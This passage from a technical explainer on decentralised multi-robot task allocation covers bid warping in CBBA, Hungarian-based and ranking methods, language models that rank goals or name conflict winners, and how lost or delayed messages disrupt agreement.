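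*Bid warping*, which Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2012, separates what an agent prefers from what it announces. The agent still uses its true gains to decide which goal to add next. The bid it sends is

announced bid = the smaller of the true gain and the lowest bid already in its bundle.

In the fuel example, X again picks the goal at 8 for a gain of 12 and then the goal at 10 for a true gain of 18, but it announces 12 for both. Y announces 11 for both, so X wins both goals after one exchange and the team earns the full 30.

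Warping works because agents see only each other's bids, not the gains behind them. The bids in a warped bundle never rise, and Johnson and colleagues prove that some set of diminishing gains would have produced exactly the same bundle. The auction therefore ends just as it would with those gains. The agent must compute the same value whenever it evaluates the same goal with the same bundle and the same information, so an agent that estimates travel times by random sampling has to reuse its samples.

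With warping, the guarantee of half applies to the announced numbers, which can be far below the true ones. Suppose X values fetching a key at 1 and, once it has the key, opening a door at 100. Y values fetching the key at 2 and has no use for the door. X announces 1 for both goals, Y wins the key with 2, and nobody opens the door. The team earns 2 when it could have earned 101. X would also lose the key without warping. The 2017 paper by Johnson and colleagues therefore guarantees that warped auctions end for every benefit formula without randomness, but guarantees a useful total only for some of them.

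CBBA with warped bids does well in simulation when the extra value comes from goals lying close together. Johnson and colleagues tested it on teams of six with 5 to 50 goals, each worth 50 minus the fuel to reach it. It scored about the same as the central greedy procedure and well above CBBA with distances from the starting point. The difference was similar when travel and service times were uncertain and goals lost value with delay. True gains also predicted the mission score more accurately, so replanning along the way changed fewer assignments.

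The method is still in use. Niziolek, Draves and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations*, simulated 108 satellites that divide up moving targets on Earth. The satellites form teams, and a command satellite bids for each team. It values a target by scheduling the team's observations with and without that target and taking the difference in score. These differences don't always diminish as the team takes on more targets, so the command satellite warps them. Conflicts between command satellites fell to zero after about 57 rounds, and the score stayed within 1% of a central planner's.

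That 1% understates what is lost without a central planner, because the score gives less credit for each repeated observation of a target. The satellites made only about half as many observations as they did under the central planner. A target that belonged to one team got no views from neighbouring teams that could also have observed it. When the satellites also combined their measurements without a ground station, they tracked 19% of the targets to within 5 kilometres, compared with 35% when a central planner assigned the targets.

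The satellites also stop sooner than is recommended in theory. In the version of CBBA that Johnson and colleagues describe, agents stop only after the bids have stayed the same for a number of rounds greater than twice the network diameter. Niziolek and colleagues found this too slow for a planning deadline, so their command satellites stop after one round without new messages or when they reach a fixed limit, usually with few or no conflicts left.

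Other designs settle conflicts without bids. In Turner, Meng and colleagues (2018), the higher-ranked agent keeps a disputed goal, so agents can value their bundles in any way.

### Bidding on whole groups

Bid warping still adds goals one at a time. In the Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm (GACA; Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), robots bid on chains of neighbouring goals, so the bid itself reflects how close the goals are to each other. A robot's bid for a chain is the distance from the end of its current route to the nearer end of the chain. In the fuel example, the goals at 8 and 10 form one chain, for which X bids 8 and Y bids 9. When claims conflict, the robots compare the total route length under each proposal. The total is 10 for X's proposal and 11 for Y's, so X gets both goals at once.

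A robot can make one such claim per round. A single claim settles several goals, so GACA typically needed about one round fewer than CBBA.

GACA's results were also more consistent than CBBA's. In the 4,000 simulated worlds, the middle half of GACA's results lay between 95% and 99% of the optimum, while the middle half of CBBA's lay between 77% and 90%. Some of CBBA's results fell below 65%. In another 3,280 problems with 5 to 20 robots and 10 to 50 goals, GACA averaged above roughly 90% of the optimum for every combination of team size and number of goals, and always finished within 14 rounds. It did worst when each robot had many goals.

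These are averages, and Rodriguez and colleagues do not prove that GACA always ends or that its total stays above some minimum. They compared it with standard CBBA, not with CBBA using warped bids, so some of the advantage may come from how standard CBBA handles travel costs. The chains also ignore where the robots start, so a chain that lies between two robots may suit neither well. GACA assumes identical robots with no limit on how many goals each can carry out.

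### Goals that depend on one another

Some missions violate the premise more directly than fuel costs do. A goal may count only if another agent has done something else first, as with the key and the door, or two goals may have to start at the same time. Whitten and colleagues point out that standard CBBA can't represent such rules, and they added two ways of bidding that can.

Under the *pessimistic* strategy, an agent bids for a dependent goal only after the goals it depends on have owners. This suits one-way dependencies. When two goals depend on each other, no agent would bid first under this strategy, so the agents use an *optimistic* one. An agent bids for one of the pair and waits for another agent to take the other. If none does within a set number of rounds, it gives up the goal, and after a set number of failed attempts it switches to the pessimistic strategy for that goal. The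 agents also exchange planned arrival times to handle timing.

The designer has to choose the waiting time and the number of attempts. A short wait makes agents give up on worthwhile pairs, and a long one delays agreement. In simulated drone missions, this version outperformed standard CBBA, mainly when there were many goals.

### Agents with different information

The first theorem doesn't require the agents' benefits to be accurate. Each step of its proof compares the agents' bids, and an agent with a wrong map can still bid less for each goal as its bundle grows. Differences in information should therefore not change the number of rounds. Choi, Brunet and How tested this in 2009 by giving simulated agents inconsistent information. As the errors grew, the convergence time didn't change, but the total benefit fell.

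The half in the second theorem then refers to the total that the agents believe they will get. The true total has a lower minimum. Suppose every agent's estimate of every benefit is within a fraction r of the truth, so that r = 0.1 means an error of up to 10%. The true total of the assignment is at least the believed total divided by 1 + r, and the believed total of the truly best assignment is at least 1 − r times its true total. Together with the factor of one half, this gives

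true total ≥ ½ · (1 − r)/(1 + r) · best true total.

With errors of up to 10%, the minimum falls from 50% to 41%, and with errors of up to 30% it falls to 27%.

Errors do more harm than their average size suggests because the highest bid wins. An agent that overestimates its benefit is more likely to win the goal than one that underestimates it, so winning bids tend to be too high. In the earlier example, C valued goal 1 at 12 instead of 4 and took it from A, who would have earned 10. An equally large underestimate would have had no effect, since C would not have won goal 1 with an accurate bid.

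According to Johnson and colleagues, a team should first agree on the facts if every agent can reach every other, bandwidth is plentiful and nothing is urgent. If parts of the network can lose contact for a while, the team needs a method that works with whatever each agent knows at the time.

### Messages that arrive and agents that cooperate

The proof of the first theorem assumes that each bid moves one hop in every round, over a fixed network that connects the whole team. Esposito and colleagues include reliable channels as a condition in their version of the theorem. In the GACA simulations every robot could hear every other, and the satellites never lost a message to a neighbour in their line of sight, so neither set of results shows how these methods perform over a poor radio link.

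Both theorems also assume that every agent keeps working, reports its bids honestly and applies the same rules. An agent that deliberately keeps bidding for goals it has lost can stop the team from ever agreeing, as Mirzaei and Esposito point out.

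## Agreeing by shared computation or a fixed rule

CBBA's total benefit can be as low as half of the best possible total because each agent sees its teammates' bids but not their alternatives. Agents can avoid this loss by sending each other their full rows of the benefit table and each solving the whole problem. Or they can send only their rankings of the goals and let a fixed rule decide who gives way.

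### Every agent solves the whole problem

*Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, the decentralised Hungarian-based algorithm (DHBA). Each agent starts with a table that contains only its own row. It runs the Hungarian method on this table, notes which goal it gets, broadcasts the table, fills in the rows it receives and repeats these steps.

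Here is DHBA on the line A–B–C, with unknown rows counted as zeros.

| Exchanges so far | A has rows | A picks | B has rows | B picks | C has rows | C picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | goal 1 | B | goal 1 | C | goal 2 |
| 1 | A, B | goal 2 | A, B, C | goal 1 | B, C | goal 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | goal 2 | A, B, C | goal 1 | A, B, C | goal 3 |

After two exchanges the team has the best assignment, with a total of 21. The price auction needed five rounds on this line, and CBAA needed two but reached only 16. DHBA always finds the best total if every message arrives, and the number of exchanges depends only on the network diameter, not on the benefits or an epsilon. But each agent sends up to a whole table instead of CBAA's single list of bids.

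An agent that acts too early can still cause a conflict. After one exchange, A and C both pick goal 2 because neither has the other's row.

In Nayak and colleagues' cost table, each entry is the distance an agent has already travelled plus its distance to the goal. The distance travelled is the same across an agent's row, so it does not affect the assignment when there are enough goals for everyone. When fewer goals than agents remain, it favours the agents that have travelled least.

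A complete table also lets agents work on objectives that bids handle badly. Johnson and colleagues point out that agents with consistent information can cooperate on goals that depend on one another. An agent that can see every route can look for the plan with the shortest makespan, or assign the key and the door to the same robot.

### When the tables differ

Agents can have different benefit tables and still agree, as long as the tables lead to the same assignment. In *Assessing Optimal Assignment under Uncertainty*, Liu and Shell calculated how much any one entry can change before the best assignment changes. If an agent-goal pair belongs to the best assignment, its benefit can fall by the difference between the best total and the best total without that pair. If the pair doesn't belong, its benefit can rise to the best total minus the most the other agents could earn from the other goals.

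For example, C doesn't take goal 2 in the best assignment. Without C and goal 2, A and B could earn at most 11, so C's benefit for goal 2 can rise from 5 to 21 − 11 = 10. The running example has these limits:

| Agent | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, can rise to 15 | 9, can fall to 4 | 2, can rise to 7 |
| B | 9, can fall to 4 | 3, can rise to 8 | 1, can rise to 6 |
| C | 4, can rise to 11 | 5, can rise to 10 | 3, can fall to −2 |

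Suppose C discovers that goal 2 is worth 12 to it, but A and B don't know this yet. On C's table, the best total is 23, with C taking goal 2. On the old table, which A and B still use, A should take goal 2. A and C both go to goal 2, and nobody goes to goal 3. If C had discovered a value of 8 instead, its table would still have differed from the others, but C would have gone to goal 3 as planned.

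These limits apply to one entry at a time. If A's own row has 13 instead of 10 for goal 1 and 6 instead of 9 for goal 2, each error is within its limit, but together they send A to goal 1, where B is also going.

Agents with identical tables can also conflict when two assignments tie. If all three agents have the value of 12, then A1, B3, C2 and A3, B1, C2 both total 23. If A follows the first and B follows the second, both go to goal 1. In *Request and Share then Assign (RASTA)*, Friedman and Han prevent this by having every robot store the rows in the same order, such as by ID number, and run the same deterministic solver.

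If all robots use the same inaccurate table, their choices won't conflict, but the assignment may be poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Task Allocation for Distributed Autonomous Robots* describes running the Hungarian method on several sets of robot positions, chosen to represent likely errors, and combining the results. In a simulated case with four robots and four goals close together, the resulting assignment had a 30% lower cost than one based on average positions alone.

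### Cloning agents to assign several goals

DHBA gives each agent one goal at a time. Samiei and Sun's *Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm for Task Allocation of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) extends it to several goals per agent with a method called DMCHBA. Each agent copies every agent's row in the assignment table until there are enough rows to cover the goals, adds dummy goals if needed to make the table square, and runs the Hungarian method once. It then takes the goals assigned to its own copies and puts them in order. In the benchmark by Lott and Honary, robots using this method sent no bids and worked from the positions and completed goals that every robot reported anyway.

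In the earlier line example, robot A is at 0, robot B is at 9, and the goals are at −3, 2 and 5. Each robot gets two copies in the matching. A is 3, 2 and 5 units from the goals and B is 12, 7 and 4 units from them, so the matching with the smallest total distance gives A the goals at −3 and 2 and B the goal at 5. CBBA reached the same division after two rounds of bidding.

The copies all measure distance from the agent's current position, so the table leaves out the distance an agent saves by visiting nearby goals in one trip. The Hungarian method therefore gives an exact solution to a simplified problem. With agent X at 0, agent Y at 19 and goals at 8 and 10, DMCHBA sends X to 8 and Y to 10, for a total distance of 17, although X could visit both goals by travelling 10.

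### Predicting teammates' plans

*Decentralized task allocation in communication contested environments* (Johnson, 2016) combines shared computation with bidding in the hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm (HIPC). Each agent plans for itself and for every teammate whose choices it can predict. It keeps only its own part of the plan and announces bids for the goals in it. The team then settles any remaining conflicts with rules like CBBA's.

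Suppose the agents on the line A–B–C know their neighbours' rows and plan by fixing the assignment with the largest benefit first, as Lott and Honary's robots do. B has all three rows, so it predicts that A will take goal 1 and C will take goal 2, and it bids for goal 3. Under CBAA, B first bid for goal 1 and lost. With HIPC, the first bids form a conflict-free assignment, although the total is still 16.

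If the agents planned with the Hungarian method instead, A would bid 9 for goal 2 and B would bid 9 for goal 1. C, without A's row, would bid 5 for goal 2. After two exchanges C would hear of A's higher bid and move to goal 3, giving a total of 21. DHBA had the same conflict after one exchange, but here C needs only A's bid to resolve it, not A's whole row.

Predictions can also leave goals undone. If B expects C to take a goal but C's battery is too low for the trip, neither will bid for it. Agents therefore compare the plans they receive with the ones they predicted. In Lott and Honary's version, an agent temporarily stops predicting a teammate that repeatedly departs from its predicted plan, but it still respects that teammate's bids. An agent that no longer predicts any teammate builds its bundle alone, as in CBBA.

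### Solving the problem in pieces

*A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment* (Chopra, Notarstefano and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for finding the exact best assignment without any robot collecting the full table. Each robot keeps its own row and runs steps of the Hungarian method on a short summary that it shares with its neighbours. The summary contains one number for each robot and one for each goal, as in the central method. It also contains a list of some *tight* pairs, whose two numbers add up to exactly the pair's benefit, and a counter of the steps the team has completed.

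Chopra and colleagues minimise costs. With benefits, the method works like this:

1. Each robot starts with its largest benefit as its own number and zero for every goal. This gives it one tight pair, which it shares.
2. A robot that has everyone's tight pairs matches as many robots to goals as it can, using tight pairs only. If every robot has a goal, the assignment is the best possible.
3. If not, some robots are competing for too few goals. Each of them looks in its own row for the pair with another goal that is closest to being tight, and adds this candidate to the summary.
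4. The first robot to collect all the candidates changes the numbers by the smallest amount that makes a new pair tight. It raises the counter by one and sends the new summary to its neighbours.
5. A robot that receives a summary with a higher counter replaces its own with it.

The running example needs two steps.

| Counter | Numbers for A, B, C | Numbers for goals 1, 2, 3 | Tight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
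| 0 | 10, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | A1, B1, C2 |
| 1 | 9, 8, 5 | 1, 0, 0 | A1, B1, C2, A2 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 3 | 3, 2, 0 | A1, B1, C2, A2, C3 |

At the start, A and B both have a tight pair with goal 1. A's pair with goal 2 is 1 short of being tight and B's is 6 short, so the smallest change is 1. The numbers for A and B fall by 1 and the number for goal 1 rises by 1, much as a price would. All three robots now compete for goals 1 and 2. Their pairs with goal 3 are 7, 7 and 2 short, so the next change is 2. The tight pairs then include A2, B1 and C3, whose total of 21 equals the sum of the six numbers. The central method used the same six numbers to prove that this assignment is the best.

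On the line A–B–C, A completes the first step after two exchanges, C completes the second after four, and the result gets back to A after six, compared with two exchanges for DHBA. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of robots, because the team may need as many steps as the square of that number and information may have to cross the network at each step. Chopra and colleagues simulated teams of 5 to 160 robots, and the average number of rounds was well below this limit.

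The method needs no epsilon, and all robots with the same counter have the same numbers and tight pairs, so they settle on one assignment even if several are equally good. A robot also knows when it has finished, because finding a tight pair for everyone proves that no assignment is better. With r robots, it can then stop sending after r − 1 more rounds. In the price auction, an agent could not tell from its own list whether a bid was still on its way. The network may change from round to round as long as there is always a path from every robot to every other, and Chopra and colleagues say this can be relaxed to a path within some bounded period.

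Small wheeled robots also used the method to perform "The Final Countdown" by driving to spots on the floor that stood for notes. A user could change the music on a tablet while the robots played, and the robots assigned the upcoming notes among themselves as they drove.

In the method of Chopra and colleagues, each message for 100 robots is about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 20 for the full table at the same precision. But the robots send a message in every round, and Friedman and Han found that this adds up to more traffic than sharing all the rows. In their method, RASTA, each robot tells its neighbours whose rows it still needs, and the neighbours forward the rows as they get them. Each robot then runs the Hungarian method alone. With 42 robots in a line, RASTA sent 3,126 messages on average and the method of Chopra and colleagues sent 25,273. With 36 robots in a line, RASTA sent 0.18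 megabytes of data and the other method sent 6.2. Friedman and Han argue that the amount of communication matters more than computing time for small robots, because a radio can use far more energy than a processor.

RASTA can save more if robots have different equipment, since a robot with a camera doesn't need the rows of robots that can only lift things. But it assumes the network and the benefits stay the same until the assignment is finished, which can take 2n − 2 rounds with n robots.

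### Ranking the goals once

Agents can also agree without sending any benefits. Each agent ranks the goals, sends its ranking to the team once, and takes its highest-ranked goal that no agent with higher priority has taken. Suppose the agents choose in index order, A, B, then C. A and B both rank the goals 1, 2, 3, and C ranks them 2, 1, 3. A takes goal 1, B takes goal 2, and C takes goal 3, for a total benefit of 10 + 3 + 3 = 16.

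Of the six possible priority orders, only B, A, C reaches 21. The rankings don't indicate this order, because A and B send the same ranking, which doesn't show that B would lose far more than A by giving up goal 1.

A fixed priority order among agents can't guarantee any share of the best total benefit. Suppose agent A values two goals at 2 and 1, and agent B values them at 100 and 0. If A chooses first, it takes the first goal and the team gets 2 instead of 101. Repeatedly making the assignment with the largest remaining benefit always achieves at least half of the best total. With a fixed priority order, however, each agent needs to share only one short list, and the agents' benefits don't have to be on the same scale.

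### Language models that rank goals

Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*, had language models produce the rankings. They generated 100 random maps of 20 by 20 cells, with 2 to 6 agents, as many goals as agents, and 15 to 30 obstacles. Each agent had its own model, which received a picture of the map, the positions of everything on it and, in some versions, a table of distances from every agent to every goal. The prompt asked the model to draft a full assignment for the team, work out its longest route, try at least one alternative and then rank the goals. The agents exchanged rankings, and the agent with the lowest index won each conflict.

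| Method | Mean makespan in steps |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 13.93 |
| GPT-4.1, new ranking at every step, with distances | 15.12 |
| GPT-4.1, one ranking, with distances | 15.50 |
| GPT-4.1, new ranking at every step, without distances | 17.67 |
| Greedy (nearest free goal, in index order) | 17.93 |
| Random assignment | 20.54 |
| LLaVA, new ranking at every step | 27.98 |

Most of the advantage over the greedy rule depended on the distance table. Ranking once was almost as good as ranking at every step, although its gap to the best possible makespan widened faster as teams grew. LLaVA, an open model that can process images, did worse than random assignment, partly because it kept changing its choices between steps.

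These agents were effectively doing shared computation, with a language model as the solver. An ordinary program could have used the same table to check all 720 assignments for six agents and find the best one almost instantly. The experiment is better evidence about how well language models coordinate than about how robots should divide goals.

### Language models that name a winner

The lowest-index rule ignores how far the losing agent has to go. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) replaces it with a decision by the models. When agents want the same goal, each asks its own copy of the same model which agent should get it. The prompt says that the other agents are identical models deciding independently. If they all name the same agent, that agent takes the goal and the others move to their next choices. If they disagree, they wait one step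 and ask again with the candidates in reverse order. If they still disagree, the goal is assigned by random draw.

Sinishaw and colleagues describe each conflict as a game in which all the agents receive the same payoff. Let aᵢ be agent i's distance to the contested goal and bᵢ its distance to its next choice. The payoff is:

- if all name agent j: minus the larger of aⱼ and the longest bᵢ among the others
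- if they disagree and at least one names itself: minus the larger of K + the longest aᵢ among those that named themselves and the longest bᵢ among the rest
- if nobody names itself: minus (the longest bᵢ + D)

The penalties K and D discourage disagreement. On a 20-cell map they are 15 and 7.5 steps.

In an example on a smaller map, with K = 6 and D = 3, robot R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. G is the first choice of both robots.

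| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 names R1** | −8 | −10 |
| **R1 names R2** | −11 | −5 |

The lowest-index rule gives G to R1, which is closer, and R2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If both robots name R2 instead, the team finishes in 5 steps.

Sinishaw and colleagues also scored each decision from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can expect to gain by changing only its own strategy. In the example, agreeing on R2 scores 1 and agreeing on R1 scores 0.2.

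They tested seven open-weight models on 100 maps, five times per map, with the same settings as before. To isolate the effect of naming a winner, they reran each trial with the same initial rankings and the lowest-index rule. The best possible mean makespan was 13.17 steps, and the greedy rule's was 16.11. Trials that ran for 100 steps counted as failures and are left out of the means.

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Mean score | Makespan, lowest index | Makespan, naming | Failures, lowest index | Failures, naming |
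|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.98 | 14.06 | 13.78 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.94 | 14.37 | 13.74 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.94 | 18.13 | 15.37 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.80 | 16.21 | 14.77 | 7 | 1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.80 | 15.26 | 14.26 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 0.48 | 18.16 | 17.07 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 0.29 | 18.26 | 17.36 | 1 | 0 |

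The models faced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of them between two agents. Naming a winner shortened the mean makespan for every model, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps, and cut failures from 37 to 9 in 3,500 trials. But Llama 3.2 found the best possible makespan less often by naming a winner (135 times) than with the lowest-index rule (145 times).

Good rankings mattered at least as much as agreement. With lowest-index priority, Gemma 4 E4B was already 1.74 steps faster than the greedy rule, and naming a winner made it another 0.63 steps faster. Qwen2.5-VL agreed on almost every conflict but ran into 1,497 of them, more than twice as many as either Gemma model, so it finished later. Both Llama models were slower than the greedy rule even with naming. Llama 3.1's agreement rate was also not far above the 50% that two agents would reach by picking names at random.

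The lowest-index rule is a weak baseline, though. The prompts listed the payoffs, so each agent could have used a short program to pick the name with the highest payoff and break ties by index. Agents with the same data would then agree on the best name every time.

All the agents in a trial also ran copies of the same model, with the randomness in its answers set to zero. This makes agreement easier, though the Llama results show that it is not enough. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test teams that mix models, such as Gemma and Llama. Two models could each be consistent but prefer different winners.

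The agents also had the same complete information about the map. In the example with R1 and R2, suppose R1 wrongly believes that R2 is 4 steps from H. R1 then calculates that the team would finish in 4 steps if R1 took G and 5 if R2 did, so it names itself. R2 has the right distance and also names itself, and both head for G. Robots with limited communication are the most likely to have such errors, and they would need a way to detect the disagreement before they could try again.

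The experiments use at most six agents per map, so they provide little evidence about large conflicts. If each agent independently named the right winner 99% of the time, all the agents involved would do so in about 98% of two-agent conflicts but only about 90% of ten-agent conflicts.

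## Lost, late and outdated messages

So far, every message on the line A–B–C has arrived in the same round it was sent. Real radio links lose messages, deliver them late or drop out for minutes. One missing bid can put two agents on the same goal and leave another goal unassigned.

### How links fail

The simplest model of message loss is *independent loss*, or Bernoulli loss, in which each copy of a message has the same chance of being lost, regardless of what happens to the other copies. A broadcast from B can therefore reach C but not A.

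Losses often come in *bursts*, for example while a building blocks the signal. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this with a link that switches between a good state and a bad one and tends to stay in its current state. In the version that Lott and Honary simulate, a link that loses 30% of its messages overall has a 94% chance of staying good from one message to the next, and an 86% chance of staying bad. The chance of losing ten messages in a row is then nearly 8%, compared with about 6 in a million for independent losses at the same overall rate.

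In *fading*, the signal weakens with distance, and reflections from nearby objects strengthen or cancel it at random. In the Rayleigh model, a message is lost if the received power is below a threshold. With one of Lott and Honary's settings for a poor radio, the chance of delivery is about 97% at 5 metres, 78% at 10 metres and 14% at 20 metres. A robot that moves away from its teammates to reach a distant goal is therefore less likely to receive their messages.

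*Delayed* messages can arrive in the wrong order or describe a bid that the sender has already withdrawn. In a *split network*, no chain of links joins one part of the team to the other, so messages can't pass between the two parts.

### A break in the line

Suppose the link between agents A and B is down when the team starts CBAA. These are the agents' lists of the highest known bids for goals 1, 2 and 3.

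| Round | A's list | B's list | C's list | Goals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the link is down | 10, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | A1, B1, C2 |
| First round after it returns | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | A1, C2 |
| Second round after it returns | 10, 5, 1 | 10, 5, 1 | 10, 5, 1 | A1, B3, C2 |

While the link is down, no agent sees a problem, because B and C agree with each other and A has heard no competing bid. A and B both head for goal 1, and nobody takes goal 3. The team earns at most 15, and either A or B makes a wasted trip. If the link returns before they set off, the break adds two rounds. If it returns after both have arrived, B has wasted the whole journey.

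The methods that usually reach 21 do no better here. In the price auction, and when every agent runs the Hungarian method on the rows it has, B and C still settle on goals 1 and 2, and A still takes goal 1. Each part of a split team can reach a conflict-free assignment, but agents in different parts may take the same goal.

In this case only the link from A to B matters, because B is the agent that has to give way and so needs the message. If B can hear A but A can't hear B, B learns of the bid of 10 and moves to goal 3 as usual.

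### Why two agents can't be certain

Suppose A holds goal 1 and B holds goal 2, for a total of 13. Swapping would raise the total to 18. If only one of them switches, both go to the same goal, so each should switch only if the other does. But the link between them sometimes loses messages.

Computer scientists know this as the *two generals problem*, after two armies that win only if they attack together and whose messengers may be captured on the way. No set of rules solves it with certainty, for the following reason:

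1. Suppose some rules guarantee that the agents either both swap or both stay, whichever messages disappear, and that they do swap in some runs. Take the run with a swap that has the fewest delivered messages.
2. Look at the last message delivered in that run, say from A to B. A hears nothing afterwards that depends on it, so A can't tell whether it arrived. A would therefore swap even if the message were lost.
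3. The rules guarantee that B does the same as A, so B would swap too. That makes a run with a swap and one delivered message fewer, which contradicts the choice in step 1.
4. The only way out is that the run had no delivered messages at all. The agents would then swap without hearing from each other, so B would give up goal 2 before it knew that A wanted it.

Adding acknowledgements doesn't help, because the sender of the last one is always in A's position. The argument rules out certainty but not very high confidence.

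CBBA and its relatives are therefore designed for *eventual agreement*. Each agent acts on its current list and corrects it when better information arrives. If the benefits stop changing and the links keep delivering some messages, the agents end up with matching lists, although none can be sure when this has happened.

### Links that come and go

How long agreement takes depends on how often the links work. In their 2009 paper, Choi, Brunet and How extended CBBA's convergence result to changing networks. The result holds if, for some number w, the links that work at some point during any w consecutive rounds together connect the whole team, even if the team is never all connected at once. For example, in a team of A, B and C, if A–B works only in odd rounds and B–C only in even rounds, w is 2.

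A time limit follows from counting who has heard a bid. As long as some agents have it and others don't, at least one link between these two groups must work within w rounds, so at least one more agent hears it. With n agents, the bid reaches everyone within w(n − 1) rounds. This number takes the place of the network diameter in the limit for a fixed network:

rounds needed ≤ number of assignments × w × (n − 1).

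For three assignments on A–B–C with w = 3, the limit is 18 rounds, compared with six when both links always work.

With random loss, no value of w is guaranteed, since a link can always fail once more. But under independent loss of 30%, a message needs only about 1.4 attempts on average to cross a link. Under the burst model with the same loss rate, an outage lasts about seven messages on average. The limit also assumes that benefits stay the same. If robots keep driving during an outage, their distances to the goals change, so the bids they exchange when the link comes back may be out of date.

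### Agents that keep their own time

Another weakness of the original CBBA on real networks is that all agents have to exchange lists synchronously. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, explain why attempts to enforce this failed. If a common clock ticked too slowly, agents sat idle. If it ticked too fast, some agents missed the round, which had the same effect as a broken link. Waiting for every agent to answer failed when one dropped out of contact.

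Their alternative is asynchronous CBBA, or ACBBA. Each agent builds its bundle and compares bids on its own schedule, and does both at the same time. Messages carry the winner of a goal, the winning bid and the time of that bid. Standard CBBA puts timestamps on agents, while ACBBA puts them on bids. An agent that receives such a message takes one of five actions:

| Action | Typical reason |
|---|---|
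| Copy the record and pass it on | The message is newer or has a better bid |
| Keep its own record and broadcast it | Its own record looks more accurate, or it wants confirmation |
| Keep its own record and stay silent | The message has nothing new, or is too old to matter |
| Clear the record and broadcast | The two records contradict each other |
| Put the current time on its own bid and broadcast it | It holds the goal and has heard a weaker claim |

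The third action reduces traffic because agents stop resending information their neighbours already have. Johnson and colleagues ran the software with eight agents, 35 goals and a limit of five goals per agent. The agents sent 956 messages, most of them within a tenth of a second, and then stopped sending.

### A claim that arrives after its release

The timestamps don't catch every old message. Take the earlier CBBA run in which A bid 5.90 for the goal at position 5 and then released it, and suppose A's route is now full. The following can happen under ACBBA's rules:

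1. A broadcasts its bid of 5.90, but the copy for B is delayed.
2. A releases the goal and broadcasts that nobody holds it. B receives this message first, and bids 4.
3. The old bid of 5.90 arrives at B. When two agents each claim a goal for themselves, the rule compares only the bids, so B gives up the goal, records A as the winner and passes this on.
4. A hears its own old bid. It knows that it doesn't hold the goal, so it broadcasts an empty bid with the current time. B clears its record and bids 4 again.

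In standard CBBA the same comparison is safe, because agents exchange messages in step and a neighbour's report about itself is always its latest one. In ACBBA the mistake normally lasts for one round trip. But if A's correction in step 4 is lost, B keeps believing that A has the goal. Neither agent has anything new to send, and nobody visits the goal. An agent can avoid the error by remembering when each teammate last sent a message about each goal, even after a release, and ignoring anything older.

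### Silence that looks like agreement

ACBBA has no final round, so Johnson and colleagues treat the network as converged when messages stop. On a poor link, messages can also stop arriving because they are being lost. Sao and colleagues' event-driven CBBA has the same weakness.

Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of the Asynchronous Consensus Based Bundle Algorithm in Lossy Network Environments*, tested the algorithm on a simulated Wi-Fi network. They placed the drones inside a circle of 50-metre radius, which kept all of them connected, and ran each of 100 scenarios 100 times. The drones used Wi-Fi's broadcast mode, in which receivers don't acknowledge messages and senders don't repeat them.

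As teams grew, duplicate assignments increased and a smaller share of messages arrived. The simulated channel errors did not depend on team size, so Rantanen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to collisions, in which drones transmit at the same time and their signals interfere. Drones in the larger teams also sent fewer messages in total and finished negotiating sooner, because they wrongly treated missing messages as agreement. A short negotiation is therefore a poor sign of success unless the number of messages that got through is also known.

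Collisions are a particular problem for ACBBA because its agents send most of their messages in a short burst at the start. In Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues (2019), *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks*, the algorithm again produced redundant assignments, which its rules are meant to prevent, under realistic network conditions. Similarly, in Lott and Honary's benchmark, ACBBA reached lasting conflict-free plans in only 9 of 100 trials at 50% independent message loss.

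### No method is best on every link

Nayak and colleagues compared CBAA, ACBBA, DHBA, HIPC and the performance impact algorithm (PI) under independent message loss, bursts of loss and fading. PI is a relative of CBBA in which an agent that loses a goal keeps its later goals and recalculates their worth. The researchers measured the longest distance any agent travelled and the largest number of messages any agent sent.

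When the agents knew the targets in advance and had good links, the longest route any agent travelled was generally shortest with ACBBA. Over poor links, ACBBA and PI were among the best. When the agents first had to search for the targets, they again travelled least with ACBBA over good links. HIPC and CBAA did best over poor links, where agents usually travelled less with HIPC but sent fewer messages with CBAA. CBAA's agents commit to one goal at a time, so they may have less of a plan to undo when old information turns out to be wrong.

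Nayak and colleagues chose each method's settings in trials with perfect communication. These included the maximum bundle size, which was 25 goals for ACBBA when the targets were known. A team that expects poor links would probably choose different settings, which could change the ranking of the methods.

Auctions with an auctioneer also differ in how they degrade as communication worsens. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, compared six of them in simulation, with communication ranging from perfect to none, and also flew real quadrotors. Many of the auctions performed similarly when every message arrived, but the best choice changed as communication got worse. G-Prim, which generalises an older auction based on trees connecting robots and goals, did relatively well when communication was poor.

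### Negotiating only after an event

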